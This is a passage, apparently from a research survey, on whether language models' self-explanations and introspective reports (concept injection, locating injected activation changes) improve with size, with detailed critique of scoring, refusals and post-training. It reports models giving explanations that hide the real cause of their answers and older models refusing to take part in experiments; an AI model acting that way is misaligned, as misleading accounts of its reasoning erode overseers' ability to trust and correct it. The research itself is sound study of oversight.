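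### When the task needs written steps

If silent solving causes the apparent decline in large models, the decline should disappear on a task they can't solve silently. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, built such a task. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model must track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each. Without these written steps, no capable model in the study, up to 14B parameters, did better than chance on four or more swaps. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from it.

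| Qwen3 model (post-trained) | Follows the altered step | Follows it, when its own earlier steps were right | Solves two swaps without writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 18% | 44% | 9% |
| 1.7B | 85% | 86% | 23% |
| 4B | 91% | 91% | 46% |
| 8B | 94% | 94% | 45% |
| 14B | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Reliance on the written steps rose with size here, as it did in Gemma 3 (27%, 85% and 98% at 1B, 4B and 12B) and Llama 3 (7%, 29% and 73% at 1B, 3B and 8B). The last column suggests how this trend could reverse. Xin expects models' reliance on short chains to fall eventually, as they learn to do two swaps without writing them out.

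This measure also depends on ability, but in the opposite direction. To count as following the altered step, a model must carry out all the remaining swaps correctly. Across 25 models, the follow rate correlated at 0.99 with the share of runs in which the model's own steps were right up to the edit. Xin argues that size still matters once correctness is held fixed, because the trend persists in the third column. But that column only requires correct steps before the edit, and a small model can still make mistakes after it. The 0.6B model mostly lost track or gave no usable answer. It returned to the true arrangement in only 3% of altered runs, so it rarely ignored the written step and relied on a correct unwritten calculation instead.

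### Whether the explanation names the cause

Written steps can influence an answer without describing all of its causes. An explanation given after the answer can't have influenced it, but may still describe its causes correctly. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested how faithfully explanations describe an answer's causes in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which covered 75 models from 13 families, with known sizes from 0.5B to 72B parameters.

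Researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one question, a teacher told her students to be quiet in a museum, and the model had to judge the claim that she wanted them to enjoy the trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed Qwen2.5 72B's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the word. In another question, adding "greyish" before "building" changed the model's answer from "neutral" (99.8% probability) to "entailment" (93.8%), but its explanation did not mention the colour.

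An older version of this test counted only how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, meaning mentions of words that had no effect on the answer. One way to combine the two is the correlation φ between a word's changing the answer and its appearing in the explanation. With hit rate h, false-alarm rate f, and k words that change the answer for every one that doesn't,

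φ = √k (h − f) / √((hk + f)((1 − h)k + 1 − f)).

The k in this formula can create a false trend. Suppose explanations mention 60% of the words that changed the answer and 20% of the others. If one inserted word in ten changes the answer, φ is 0.28. If only 1.4% do, as with Qwen2.5 72B on one of the three datasets, φ is 0.12. So a larger model whose answers changed less often when random words were inserted would score worse, even if its explanations were just as good.

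To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues devised F-AUROC, which uses only the hit and false-alarm rates. The model in the example would score 0.70 in both cases. They asked each chat model for explanations of five lengths and calculated the area under the resulting curve. Longer explanations mention more words of both kinds. Within each family, larger models had higher scores. All the measures rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC tracked it most closely.

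This is the broadest evidence that self-explanation improves with size, but it doesn't establish that larger models have better access to their own workings. The questions test common sense, and a capable model may solve them much as a person would. A plausible, human-sounding explanation would then often be correct, even from a model with no such access. The scoring is also crude, since an explanation counts as mentioning the inserted word even if it describes the word as irrelevant.

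In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) let the model choose the change. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models classified a text, then tried to flip their own classification with as small an edit as possible. Their success rate correlated with model size at 0.87 and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling. That adds up to about 74 points from 1B to 70B, so the trend can't continue for long. Larger models also write better edits in general, and another model's edits might have flipped the classification just as often. When the models were told to identify the key evidence first, their edits matched human reasoning better but flipped fewer classifications.

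### Whether an explanation helps others predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a follow-up that Siegel co-wrote, asks whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answers to similar questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* the score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

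If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. Scores rose with each increase in size across six Qwen3 models and tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among commercial models. The study suggests that size helps only up to a modest level of capability.

Some explanations misled all five predicting models. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. The rate of such misleading explanations fell from 15.1% at 0.6B to 7.4% at 32B in Qwen3, and from 12.9% at 1B to 6.2% at 27B in Gemma 3. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower rate than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (6.4% versus 8.8%), but Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than the smaller Flash (7.8% versus 5.8%), a difference too large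 for sampling error to explain.

A model's answers don't have to be correct for it to score well on this measure, but randomness in those answers limits its score, as it does in self-prediction. The highest possible scores were 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Their actual scores were nearly equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, so Qwen3 came closer to its limit. If small models are less consistent, that alone will lower their scores.

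Size matters less for whether a model reports that a hint influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), training method and model family predicted this better than parameter count did across twelve open reasoning models. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well another model could tell from the reasoning whether a cue had influenced the answer, using a score that counts both hits and false alarms. Qwen3 4B and 235B both scored 35% at first and differed only after training to make their reasoning more faithful, when they scored 61% and 70%.

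## Noticing an injected concept, from 0.5B to 405B parameters

In concept injection, the experimenter adds a pattern to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. Unlike most tests of explanations, this gives the experimenter a known cause to check the model's answer against. Researchers have run the test on models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Detection does not rise steadily over that range, and changing the scoring, the injection strength or the prompt can change a model's result more than most increases in size do.

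### How concept injection works

The test comes from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average recording for other words leaves a vector v that stands for bread in particular. In a new conversation that has nothing to do with bread, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h at that layer with

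h + αv,

where α is the injection strength.

In the new conversation, the researcher first tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials but not others. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply. Another model judges the reply, which must be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept.

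That last condition matters because the injection also makes the model more likely to write the concept's name. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought. It may have noticed the odd word in its own text rather than the injection.

Lindsey tested nine commercial Claude models on 50 concepts. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, the commercial models never reported one. If the 20% comes from one trial per concept, its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 33%.

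The injection strength has to fall within a fairly narrow range, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its reply or garbled it. With a strong injection of "dust", for example, it described a speck of dust instead of reporting a thought about dust. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect.

Lindsey found no strong relation between performance and general capability among the models below the top two. Anthropic does not disclose the models' sizes, so this ranking could not establish a size trend. The comparison also used the best layer and strength for each model, which inflates weak models' scores. If a model's true success rate is 5% at each of 30 settings and a researcher tests 50 concepts at each, the best setting will typically show about 12%. Differences of a few points between the weaker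 models may therefore be due to chance.

Post-training made a clear difference. Some older commercial models were reluctant to take part in the exercise. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which share a base model with the commercial version but have post-training that discourages refusals. Some of these often reported injections on control trials, where there were none. But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported injections significantly more often when a concept had been injected than on control trials. The base models Lindsey tested raised many false alarms, and none scored above zero overall.

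This overall score is the rate of correct naming minus the false-alarm rate. A model that guesses would be expected to score below zero, because a yes is enough for a false alarm but a success also requires naming the right concept. For example, a model that answers yes on 40% of all trials, with or without an injection, and never names the concept scores −40 points. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a model answers yes less often when a concept is injected.

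### Refusals counted as false alarms

Two people have run concept injection on the same six sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of chat models from Alibaba. One of them ran 24,600 trials, injecting four concepts (silence, fear, celebration and ocean) at several layers and strengths. The model had to say whether it noticed anything unusual about its processing. Net detection is again the rate of correct naming minus the false-alarm rate.

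| Model | Refusals | Correct on injected trials | False alarms on control trials | Net detection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.8% | 21.5% | 56.2% | −34.8 |
| 1.5B | 19.5% | 26.1% | 38.9% | −12.8 |
| 3B | 3.5% | 33.9% | 5.5% | 28.4 |
| 7B | 3.1% | 39.8% | 8.5% | 31.3 |
| 14B | 0.2% | 42.4% | 1.4% | 41.1 |
| 32B | 43.9% | 15.9% | 64.6% | −48.8 |

Net detection rises at every step up to 14B and then collapses at 32B, mostly because of the scoring. The 32B model often replied that, as an AI, it does not have thoughts or feelings, and the judge marked every such refusal as a failure. This is reasonable on injected trials, because the model has missed the injection. But a failure on a control trial counts as a false alarm, even though a model that denies having thoughts has not claimed to detect one. The 32B model refused on about 65% of control trials, which accounts for nearly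 all of its false alarms. When it did not refuse, its false-alarm rate was 0.8%.

Excluding refusals, the 32B model's net detection is 20.0 points. Counting them as denials would leave almost no false alarms and a net detection of about 16 points. Both figures are far better than −48.8 but less than half of the 14B model's 41.1.

Excluding refusals creates a new problem, because injection makes refusals rarer. On injected trials, the 32B model refused 58.4% of the time at strength 1.5, 23.1% at strength 3, 2.2% at strength 5 and never at strength 8. On control trials, the rate stayed between 62% and 68%. Excluding refusals therefore removes about two-thirds of the control trials but less than a quarter of the injected ones, mostly those with weak injections. If all four strengths had equal numbers of trials, the weakest would supply 13% of the remaining injected trials instead of 25%. The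 14B model almost never refused, so its score still reflects the full mix of strengths.

This selection can't explain why the 32B model scores below the 14B model. The 32B model refused on about 23% of injected trials, but even if it had named the concept correctly in all of them, its rate of correct naming would have been about 39%, slightly below the 14B model's 42%. Its training might still explain the lower score, since a model that has learned to deny having thoughts may also deny an injection without openly refusing to answer.

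Refusals also affect the scores of the smallest models. Excluding refusals raises the 1.5B model's score from −12.8 to 13.2. The 0.5B model refused just as often, but the revised results keep its original score of −34.8, so the revised curve counts refusals for one of its two smallest models but not the other.

The experimenter concluded that introspection scales cleanly from 3B to 32B after allowing for refusals. This conclusion relies on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a version trained for programming, which never refused and had a net detection of 58.5 points. But the experiment included the coding version only at 32B, so comparing it with the 14B chat model changes both size and training. At 32B, the coding model is 38.5 points ahead of the chat model even when refusals are excluded, about three times the whole rise from 3B to 14B. The coding models improve from 14B to 32B only if coding training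 adds less than 17.4 points at 14B, which can't be known without testing the 14B coding model.

Detection also depends heavily on the concept. Averaged over the 3B, 7B and 14B models, net detection was 66.2 points for silence, 33.9 for fear, 21.3 for celebration and 16.8 for ocean. Silence accounts for nearly half of the total, and it may be unusually easy to name by accident, because a model that detects nothing may well describe its processing as quiet. Even thousands of trials on four concepts can't show how well the models would detect others.

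### An injection too weak to notice

*Same size, different mind* reports the other experiment on these models, which used six concepts and 216 trials per model in each condition. It included trials with no injection and control trials with a random vector of the same length as the concept vector.

The first run found no successes at any size. The control trials also scored zero, and the judge correctly recognized an ideal report written as a test. The 32B coding model scored 0 of 216, although earlier work had reported detection in that model, so the experimenter suspected the method rather than the models' size and measured how much the injection changed the model's probabilities for the next token. It had barely changed them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was 0.012 for the concept vector and 0.009 for a random one.

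The original injection strength came from a companion study that had looked for the strongest effect on a model's writing that left the text coherent. It turned out to be roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than the strengths in Lindsey's experiment. The experimenter switched to α = 2, one of the strengths that had worked best in Lindsey's experiment, and fixed it before seeing any new detection results. The judge had also recorded some grades as failures when the account ran out of credit, so the experimenter replaced it with one that stops on an error.

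The chat models then gave these results on injected trials:

| Model | Names the concept | Says yes | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.5B | 0% | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| 3B | 0% | 17.6% | 86.1% |
| 7B | 0% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| 14B | 0% | 2.3% | 89.4% |
| 32B | 0% | 47.2% | 94.4% |

The first column is flat, but some of its zeros are more informative than others. A success requires a coherent reply, and the 0.5B model gave only one in 216 trials, so its score is almost no evidence about whether it can detect an injection. The 32B model gave 204 coherent replies but never named the concept.

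The low coherence of the small models may be another problem of strength. What matters to a model is probably how large the injection is relative to its own activations,

α‖v‖ / ‖h‖,

where ‖v‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Using the same α at every size does not keep this ratio the same. An injection that suits the 32B model may overwhelm the 0.5B model, though a model that small may also struggle with the question anyway. In the four-concept experiment, even two models of the same size differed. The coding model did best at strength 3 and the 32B chat model at 4 to 5.

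The rate of saying yes changes direction three times. The 7B model said yes in 66 of 216 trials, the 14B model in 5 and the 32B model in 102. These swings are far too large to be sampling noise. The 32B model never said yes without an injection, so it wasn't simply agreeing out of habit. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that an injection can make a small model more likely to say yes to any question, so these rates can't count as detection without further controls.

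The two experiments disagree about the same models. At 14B, the model named the concept correctly on 42% of trials in one experiment and on none of 216 in the other (upper 95% limit below 2%). Both required the model to name the concept, but they used different concepts, injection strengths, layers and judges. At least one of these differences must affect the results far more than any step in size between 3B and 14B.

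They do agree that the coding model beats the chat model at 32B. In *Same size, different mind*, the coding model named the concept in 5 of 216 trials (2.3%). The reported 95% interval, 1.4% to 2.8%, is much too narrow for five successes. The trials used three random seeds with 72 trials each, and the ends of the interval match one success per seed (1/72) and two successes per seed (2/72). The five successes could have been split one, two and two, so the interval seems to reflect only the spread between seeds.

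The Wilson interval is a better choice for a proportion this close to zero. With p the observed proportion, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 5 of 216 trials, this gives an interval of about 1.0% to 5.3%. The comparison with the chat model is less certain than the reported interval suggests. If chance alone divided five successes between two groups of 216 trials, all five would land in the same group about 6% of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

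The evidence that the coding model sometimes names an injected concept is stronger. The two control groups together had no successes in 432 trials, and Fisher's test against them gives p of about 0.004. Both calculations treat the trials as independent, though, and the five successes could all involve the same concept. The experimenter notes that the difference between the two models was observed in a single pair and lists luck as a possible explanation. The much larger difference in the four-concept experiment makes luck less likely.

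### A null result at 405B

An independent researcher repeated Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 injected trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The model is more than twelve times the size of the largest Qwen2.5 model in those two experiments, which suggests that size alone is not enough for detection. At low strengths the model wrote coherent text but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. A finer search around the crossover found no strength at which it named the concept in coherent text.

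The researcher tentatively concluded that detection comes from Anthropic's particular post-training at the scale of its largest models. The experiment had several limits. For example, the researcher used a compressed 8-bit version of the model to fit it on rented hardware, and the compression could have disturbed the activations.

The 400 trials also covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps". If a model always detected one concept in five and never detected the rest, it would miss both of two randomly chosen concepts 64% of the time, no matter how often the researcher tested them. Real differences between concepts can be almost this extreme. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" 0% of the time.

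The choice of layer was probably the most serious limit, because the null result came from the part of the network where detection is rarest. The main test used layer 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through, because that depth had worked best in Claude, and further searches covered layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model with 821 concepts at eight layers from 20 to 90. The model reported an injection on 4.3% of trials at layer 70 but 31.7% at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through. It named the right concept on 12.9% of trials at layer 30, compared with 0.7% at layer 80. It raised no false alarms in 50 control trials.

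These rates are not directly comparable with Claude's 20%. Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies and kept only injection strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at the best layer. Their grader was also lenient, accepting answers such as "weather" for "lightning". Even so, the results show that Llama 405B sometimes reports an injection, and that testing only one depth can make a large model look incapable.

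Qwen3-235B, the other model tested, did better than the larger Llama model, reporting an injection on up to 53.9% of trials, also at layer 30. It has far fewer total parameters than the Llama model and, as a mixture of experts, uses only 22 billion of them per token. But the models also differ in family and training, and the experiments used different injection strengths for each, so this is weak evidence about size.

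### Detecting a change and naming it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 405B, at 21.3%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas one would expect them to resemble the injected concept if the models could partly identify it.

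Two further experiments changed naming more than detection. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the setup by saying "Ok". When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with the concept's name, correct naming in Qwen3-235B rose by up to 17.7 points, while detection rose by at most 11.4. Neither model raised false alarms on the control trials, even though the out-of-place word was visible in the conversation. When they stopped the injection before Qwen3-235B began its reply, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often for injections at the deeper layers. The injection seems to help with naming largely by pushing the model to write the word.

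Detection and naming may change differently with model size, and a score that requires both would hide the difference. The Qwen2.5 32B chat model is a possible example. It said yes on 47% of injected trials but never named the concept, so scoring only naming would rate it the same as the 0.5B model.

Models that report an injected concept may also be detecting that something is odd, rather than that someone has changed their activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both detected real injections with very few false alarms, also reported many of these prompts as injections. When the researchers added a manipulated prompt as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

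A size trend on the standard test would not show that larger models have better access to their own workings, because a model that gets better at noticing any oddity would also improve on the test. Singh and colleagues did not find a simple size trend. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, although it is larger than both models that succeeded.

### A prompt that helps one model and misleads another

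The same Qwen2.5-72B detects injections well when researchers ask differently. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inject a concept only while the model processes the first exchange of a conversation, and remove it before asking about it. The model therefore has to rely on information stored from the earlier text rather than react to a continuing disturbance. It also can't infer the injection from anything it wrote, because its first reply is fixed in advance.

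They measure the probability of "yes" and "no" directly instead of collecting written replies. Their accuracy score is

½ [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)],

so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The main prompt explains that a researcher can inject concepts into the model's activations. In one condition, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add a document that describes how a model could gain access to its earlier internal states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

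| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |

The Llama model is by far the best of the three without the document and by far the worst with it. For the 32B model, the document raised the probability of "yes" on injected trials from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms stayed below 1%. For Llama, false alarms rose to 97%. The accuracy formula implies that its probability of "yes" on injected trials was about 73%, so it was more likely to report an injection when there was none than when there was one. The document seems to have made Llama more likely to say yes without helping it detect injections.

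The content of the document affected accuracy only in some models. With the 32B model and this description of the experiment, other texts of similar length, including meaningless Latin and a cheerful passage on gardening, brought accuracy to at most 57%. With Qwen2.5-72B, any document brought accuracy to between 79% and 94%. When a vaguer question asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient, the 32B model's accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with the Latin. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning a model's internals directly may trigger a trained denial that the vaguer wording avoids.

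The 72B Qwen model scores higher than the 32B one with both prompts in the table, by about 5 points without the document and 19 with it. This is the closest these results come to a comparison across sizes, but one is a chat model and the other a coding model. The injection strengths also differed, at 20 for the 32B model and 10 for the 72B. With the vaguer question and the Latin, the 32B model comes within 5 points of the larger model's 88.6%. The prompt that gives one model its best score can understate another's ability to detect the injection, so using the same prompt for every size does not guarantee a fair comparison.

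### How post-training shapes the reports

In these experiments, models of the same size with different post-training repeatedly show large differences. To explain this, Macar and colleagues propose that one part of post-training makes accurate reports possible and another suppresses them.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injected ones, so it could not tell them apart. To find out when this changes, the researchers tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B saved after each stage of training. The base model and the next version, which was trained to imitate good replies, both raised many false alarms. The ability first appeared after preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. False alarms then fell to almost zero, and the model detected some of the real injections.

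The comparison between better and worse replies seems to be the essential part of preference training. When Macar and colleagues ran their own preference training on the version that had only learned by imitation, its detection rate ended up 14.4 points above its false-alarm rate. When they trained on the better replies alone, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate. When they kept the pairs but shuffled which reply counted as better, the two rates were nearly equal.

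Researchers looking inside Gemma 3 27B found a set of features that push it to answer "no" by default. An injection disturbs many earlier features, which weaken that default. If they weaken it enough, the model reports an injected thought. This mechanism is much weaker in the base model, which is consistent with the idea that post-training builds it.

Training a model to refuse seems to make it worse at detecting injected concepts. Other researchers had found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's activations. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction from Gemma 3 27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its rate of both detecting and correctly naming a concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose too, but only from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models between 8B and 32B showed similar effects.

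This account fits the pattern of the four-concept results for Qwen2.5. The two smallest models failed on many control trials, as base models do, and the 32B model often refused. If the balance between these two effects of training changes with size, reports can get worse even when detection does not. This is still a hypothesis for Qwen2.5, which could be tested directly by removing the refusal direction at all six sizes and repeating the experiment.

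There is also evidence that models' earlier layers contain information that their written answers leave out. Researchers can apply a model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to an earlier layer to see which answer is most probable at that point. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% at around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar rise and fall in Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B on trials where the models went on to deny an injection. In a curve based only on written answers, all of these trials would count as failures to detect.

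Much of this hidden ability may be easy to bring out. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to make Gemma 3 27B report injections more readily, and added it to the model's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 points, still with no false alarms. This gain, with no change in model size, was nearly six times the rise in net detection from 3B to 14B in the four-concept experiment.

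## Locating a change in activations

When an experimenter injects a concept and the model says it notices something, the injection may just have made the word "yes" more likely. Asking the model where the change is, instead of whether there is one, avoids this problem. Models with a few billion parameters can do far better than chance on such questions, and larger models usually do better. But the trend with size can weaken or reverse, depending on how researchers average the scores and whether they train the models first.

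### An injection that produces a yes

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for this bias in Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" while it read a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", then asked whether it had detected one. They measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO", where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. Without an injection the difference was −3.96, a strong preference for "NO". They counted any rise above that baseline as a detection. By this measure the model detected 97.3% of the strongest injections at layer 0, where chance is 50%.

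They then repeated the injections but asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the same layer and strength, the injection raised the logit difference by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. They could correlate that highly even if one were always twice the other, so the average gap between them, −0.01 ± 0.03 logits, is better evidence. The injection had the same effect on both kinds of question, so the results show no sign of detection.

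A count of written answers could miss this bias, because adding 3.19 to −3.96 gives −0.77 and the model would still prefer no on average. But its probability of choosing yes over no would rise from about 2% to 32%. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 similar control questions and found no extra yes answers, so the bias may fade in larger models. If so, hit rates alone could make detection seem to get worse with size.

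### Which sentence, and which is stronger

Hahami and colleagues devised two forced-choice tests to avoid this bias. In sentence localization, the model reads ten numbered sentences while the experimenter adds a concept vector to the activations for one of them. The experimenter also supplies the start of the answer, up to the word "SENTENCE", and takes the number with the highest logit as the model's choice. The experimenter repeats this for each sentence in turn, so a model that always names the same sentence scores exactly 10%.

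In strength comparison, the experimenter injects the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, for example 3 and 7, and the model must say which injection is stronger. The experimenter then swaps the strengths, so a model that always chooses the first sentence scores 50%.

Llama 3.1 8B located the injection 88% of the time when it was applied at layer 2 with a strength of 5, and picked the stronger of two injections 83% of the time at layer 3. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was applied at later layers. Localization was at or below chance from layer 11 of the model's 32 layers onward.

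A forced choice can't show whether the model would have reported an injection unprompted, because the supplied answer implies there was one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a version that fixes this. The model sees ten labelled tokens and must answer with one label or "none". The test also includes runs with the same text and no injection, so researchers can measure both false alarms and localization with a single question.

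### Best settings and average settings

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, three members of the same team ran both tests on three sizes of Llama and three of Gemma 4. Their localization results for Llama give three different pictures of the effect of size:

| Model | Best setting, five sentences (chance 20%) | Average over settings, ten sentences (chance 10%) | Same average after fine-tuning |
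|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The first column rises steeply, the second barely rises and the third falls, but the columns use different settings. For the first, the researchers tested 1,000 concepts at every third layer with six strengths from 1 to 250, and kept each model's best combination of layer and strength. For the other two, they tested 50 concepts left out of training and averaged over every third layer and strengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10.

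They also reported accuracy at the best single setting in the ten-sentence test before fine-tuning, which was 15.4% for the 1B model and 100% for both larger models. These peaks are hard to reconcile with the first column, since choosing among ten sentences should be harder than choosing among five. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because 15.4% is consistent with 77 correct answers in 500 trials. The two tests used different concepts and may have worded the prompt differently. Whatever the reason, the 3B model's best score is 65% in one part of the paper and 100% in another, so the peak values are less reliable than the order of the models.

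For Gemma 4, peak accuracy on strength comparison with abstract concepts was about 85% for E2B, 90% for E4B and 95% for the 26B-A4B model. Accuracy rises at each step only if the models are ranked by total parameters, since ranking them by parameters used per token would give 85%, 95%, 90%. The researchers describe the overall trend as "not strictly monotonic" but don't name the exception in their discussion. Llama's localization accuracy and this Gemma comparison both rise at every step, so neither is the exception. The researchers call the Gemma trend "clearer" on strength comparison, which suggests that the exception is in Gemma's localization scores.

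The averages rise so little because they include many settings at which every model fails. Testing the 8B model at every third layer and four strengths gives 44 combinations. The model would reach its average of 16.8% if it localized perfectly at three or four of these and guessed at the rest. Greater depth also lowers the average. The 8B model has 32 layers and the 1B model has 16, so the 8B model's average includes many more late layers, where localization tends to fail.

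### Why fine-tuning reverses the order

The researchers fine-tuned the models on the localization test itself. In each example, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences at a randomly chosen layer and trained the model to give that sentence's number. The 1B model's accuracy rose from chance to 60.6%, while the 8B model reached only 28.3%.

The difference in depth accounts for part of this reversal. One way to adjust for it is to calculate how many settings a model would have to get perfectly right, while guessing on the rest, to reach its average. After fine-tuning, this number is 13.5 of 24 settings for the 1B model, 11.0 of 40 for the 3B model and 8.9 of 44 for the 8B model. The 1B model still leads the 8B model, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.1.

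The choice of training layers may also have favoured the small model. The paper gives a single list of layers, from 0 to 15 in steps of three, which spans the whole 1B model but only the first half of the 8B. If the researchers used this list for every size, they tested the larger models partly at depths not used in training.

Training with injections always at layer 3 gave averages of 28.2%, 22.0% and 22.7%. These correspond to 4.9, 5.3 and 6.2 perfect settings, which rise slightly with model size. The reversal therefore depends on both the training and averaging methods.

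The 8B model's training may also have been less stable. Its score after training on random noise vectors instead of concepts is 16.8% in one table, the same as before training, and 10.0% in another, which is chance.

It is also unclear how far the skill transfers. In the reported results, fine-tuning on localization raised the 1B model's average accuracy on strength comparison from 30.2% to 52.2%, with no training on that task. But chance is 50%, so on average the model went from choosing the weaker injection too often to doing about as well as guessing. Its best single setting, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, is more convincing evidence of transfer.

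The 1B model started reporting the injection's location after a little training. Its activations must therefore have carried information about the location, and its initial failure was not due to a fixed limit of its size.

### The layer can matter more than the model

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measured how the injection layer affects accuracy in the base version of OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers. The model had to pick the altered sentence out of nine, so chance was 11.1%. It was right 37.7% of the time when the injection was at layer 6 and 89.6% of the time when it was at layer 0. This 52-point gap is more than twice the difference between the best scores of Llama 3B and 8B.

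In both cases, Rubin and colleagues scaled the vector to four times the typical length of the activations at that layer, so the injection at layer 6 was not relatively weaker. The Llama experiments instead used the same absolute strengths at every layer. Activations usually grow with depth, so the late injections in those experiments may have failed partly because they were relatively small.

Hahami and colleagues propose a further reason why early injections work better. A model must carry information about the altered sentence to the point where it answers, and it does this through attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. After an injection at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. Turning that signal into an answer took more layers. The most probable answer at intermediate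 layers was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, where chance was 20%. The disturbance also faded as it passed through the network. A late injection may therefore leave too few layers for the model to use it.

Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to identify the altered sentence. With injection at layer 6, the probe was right 83.1% of the time, far more often than the model. Most of the information had reached the end of the prompt, but the model often failed to use it.

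They compared OLMo 3 7B and 32B by injecting at the same fractions of each network's depth, for example at layer 8 of 32 and layer 16 of 64. Before any training, with random parameters, a probe located injections at layer 0 with 27.6% accuracy in the 7B model and 30.5% in the 32B. The scores varied by several points between random samples of trials, and their ranges overlapped. An untrained network of either size therefore carries some information about the location, and the larger one carries little more, if any.

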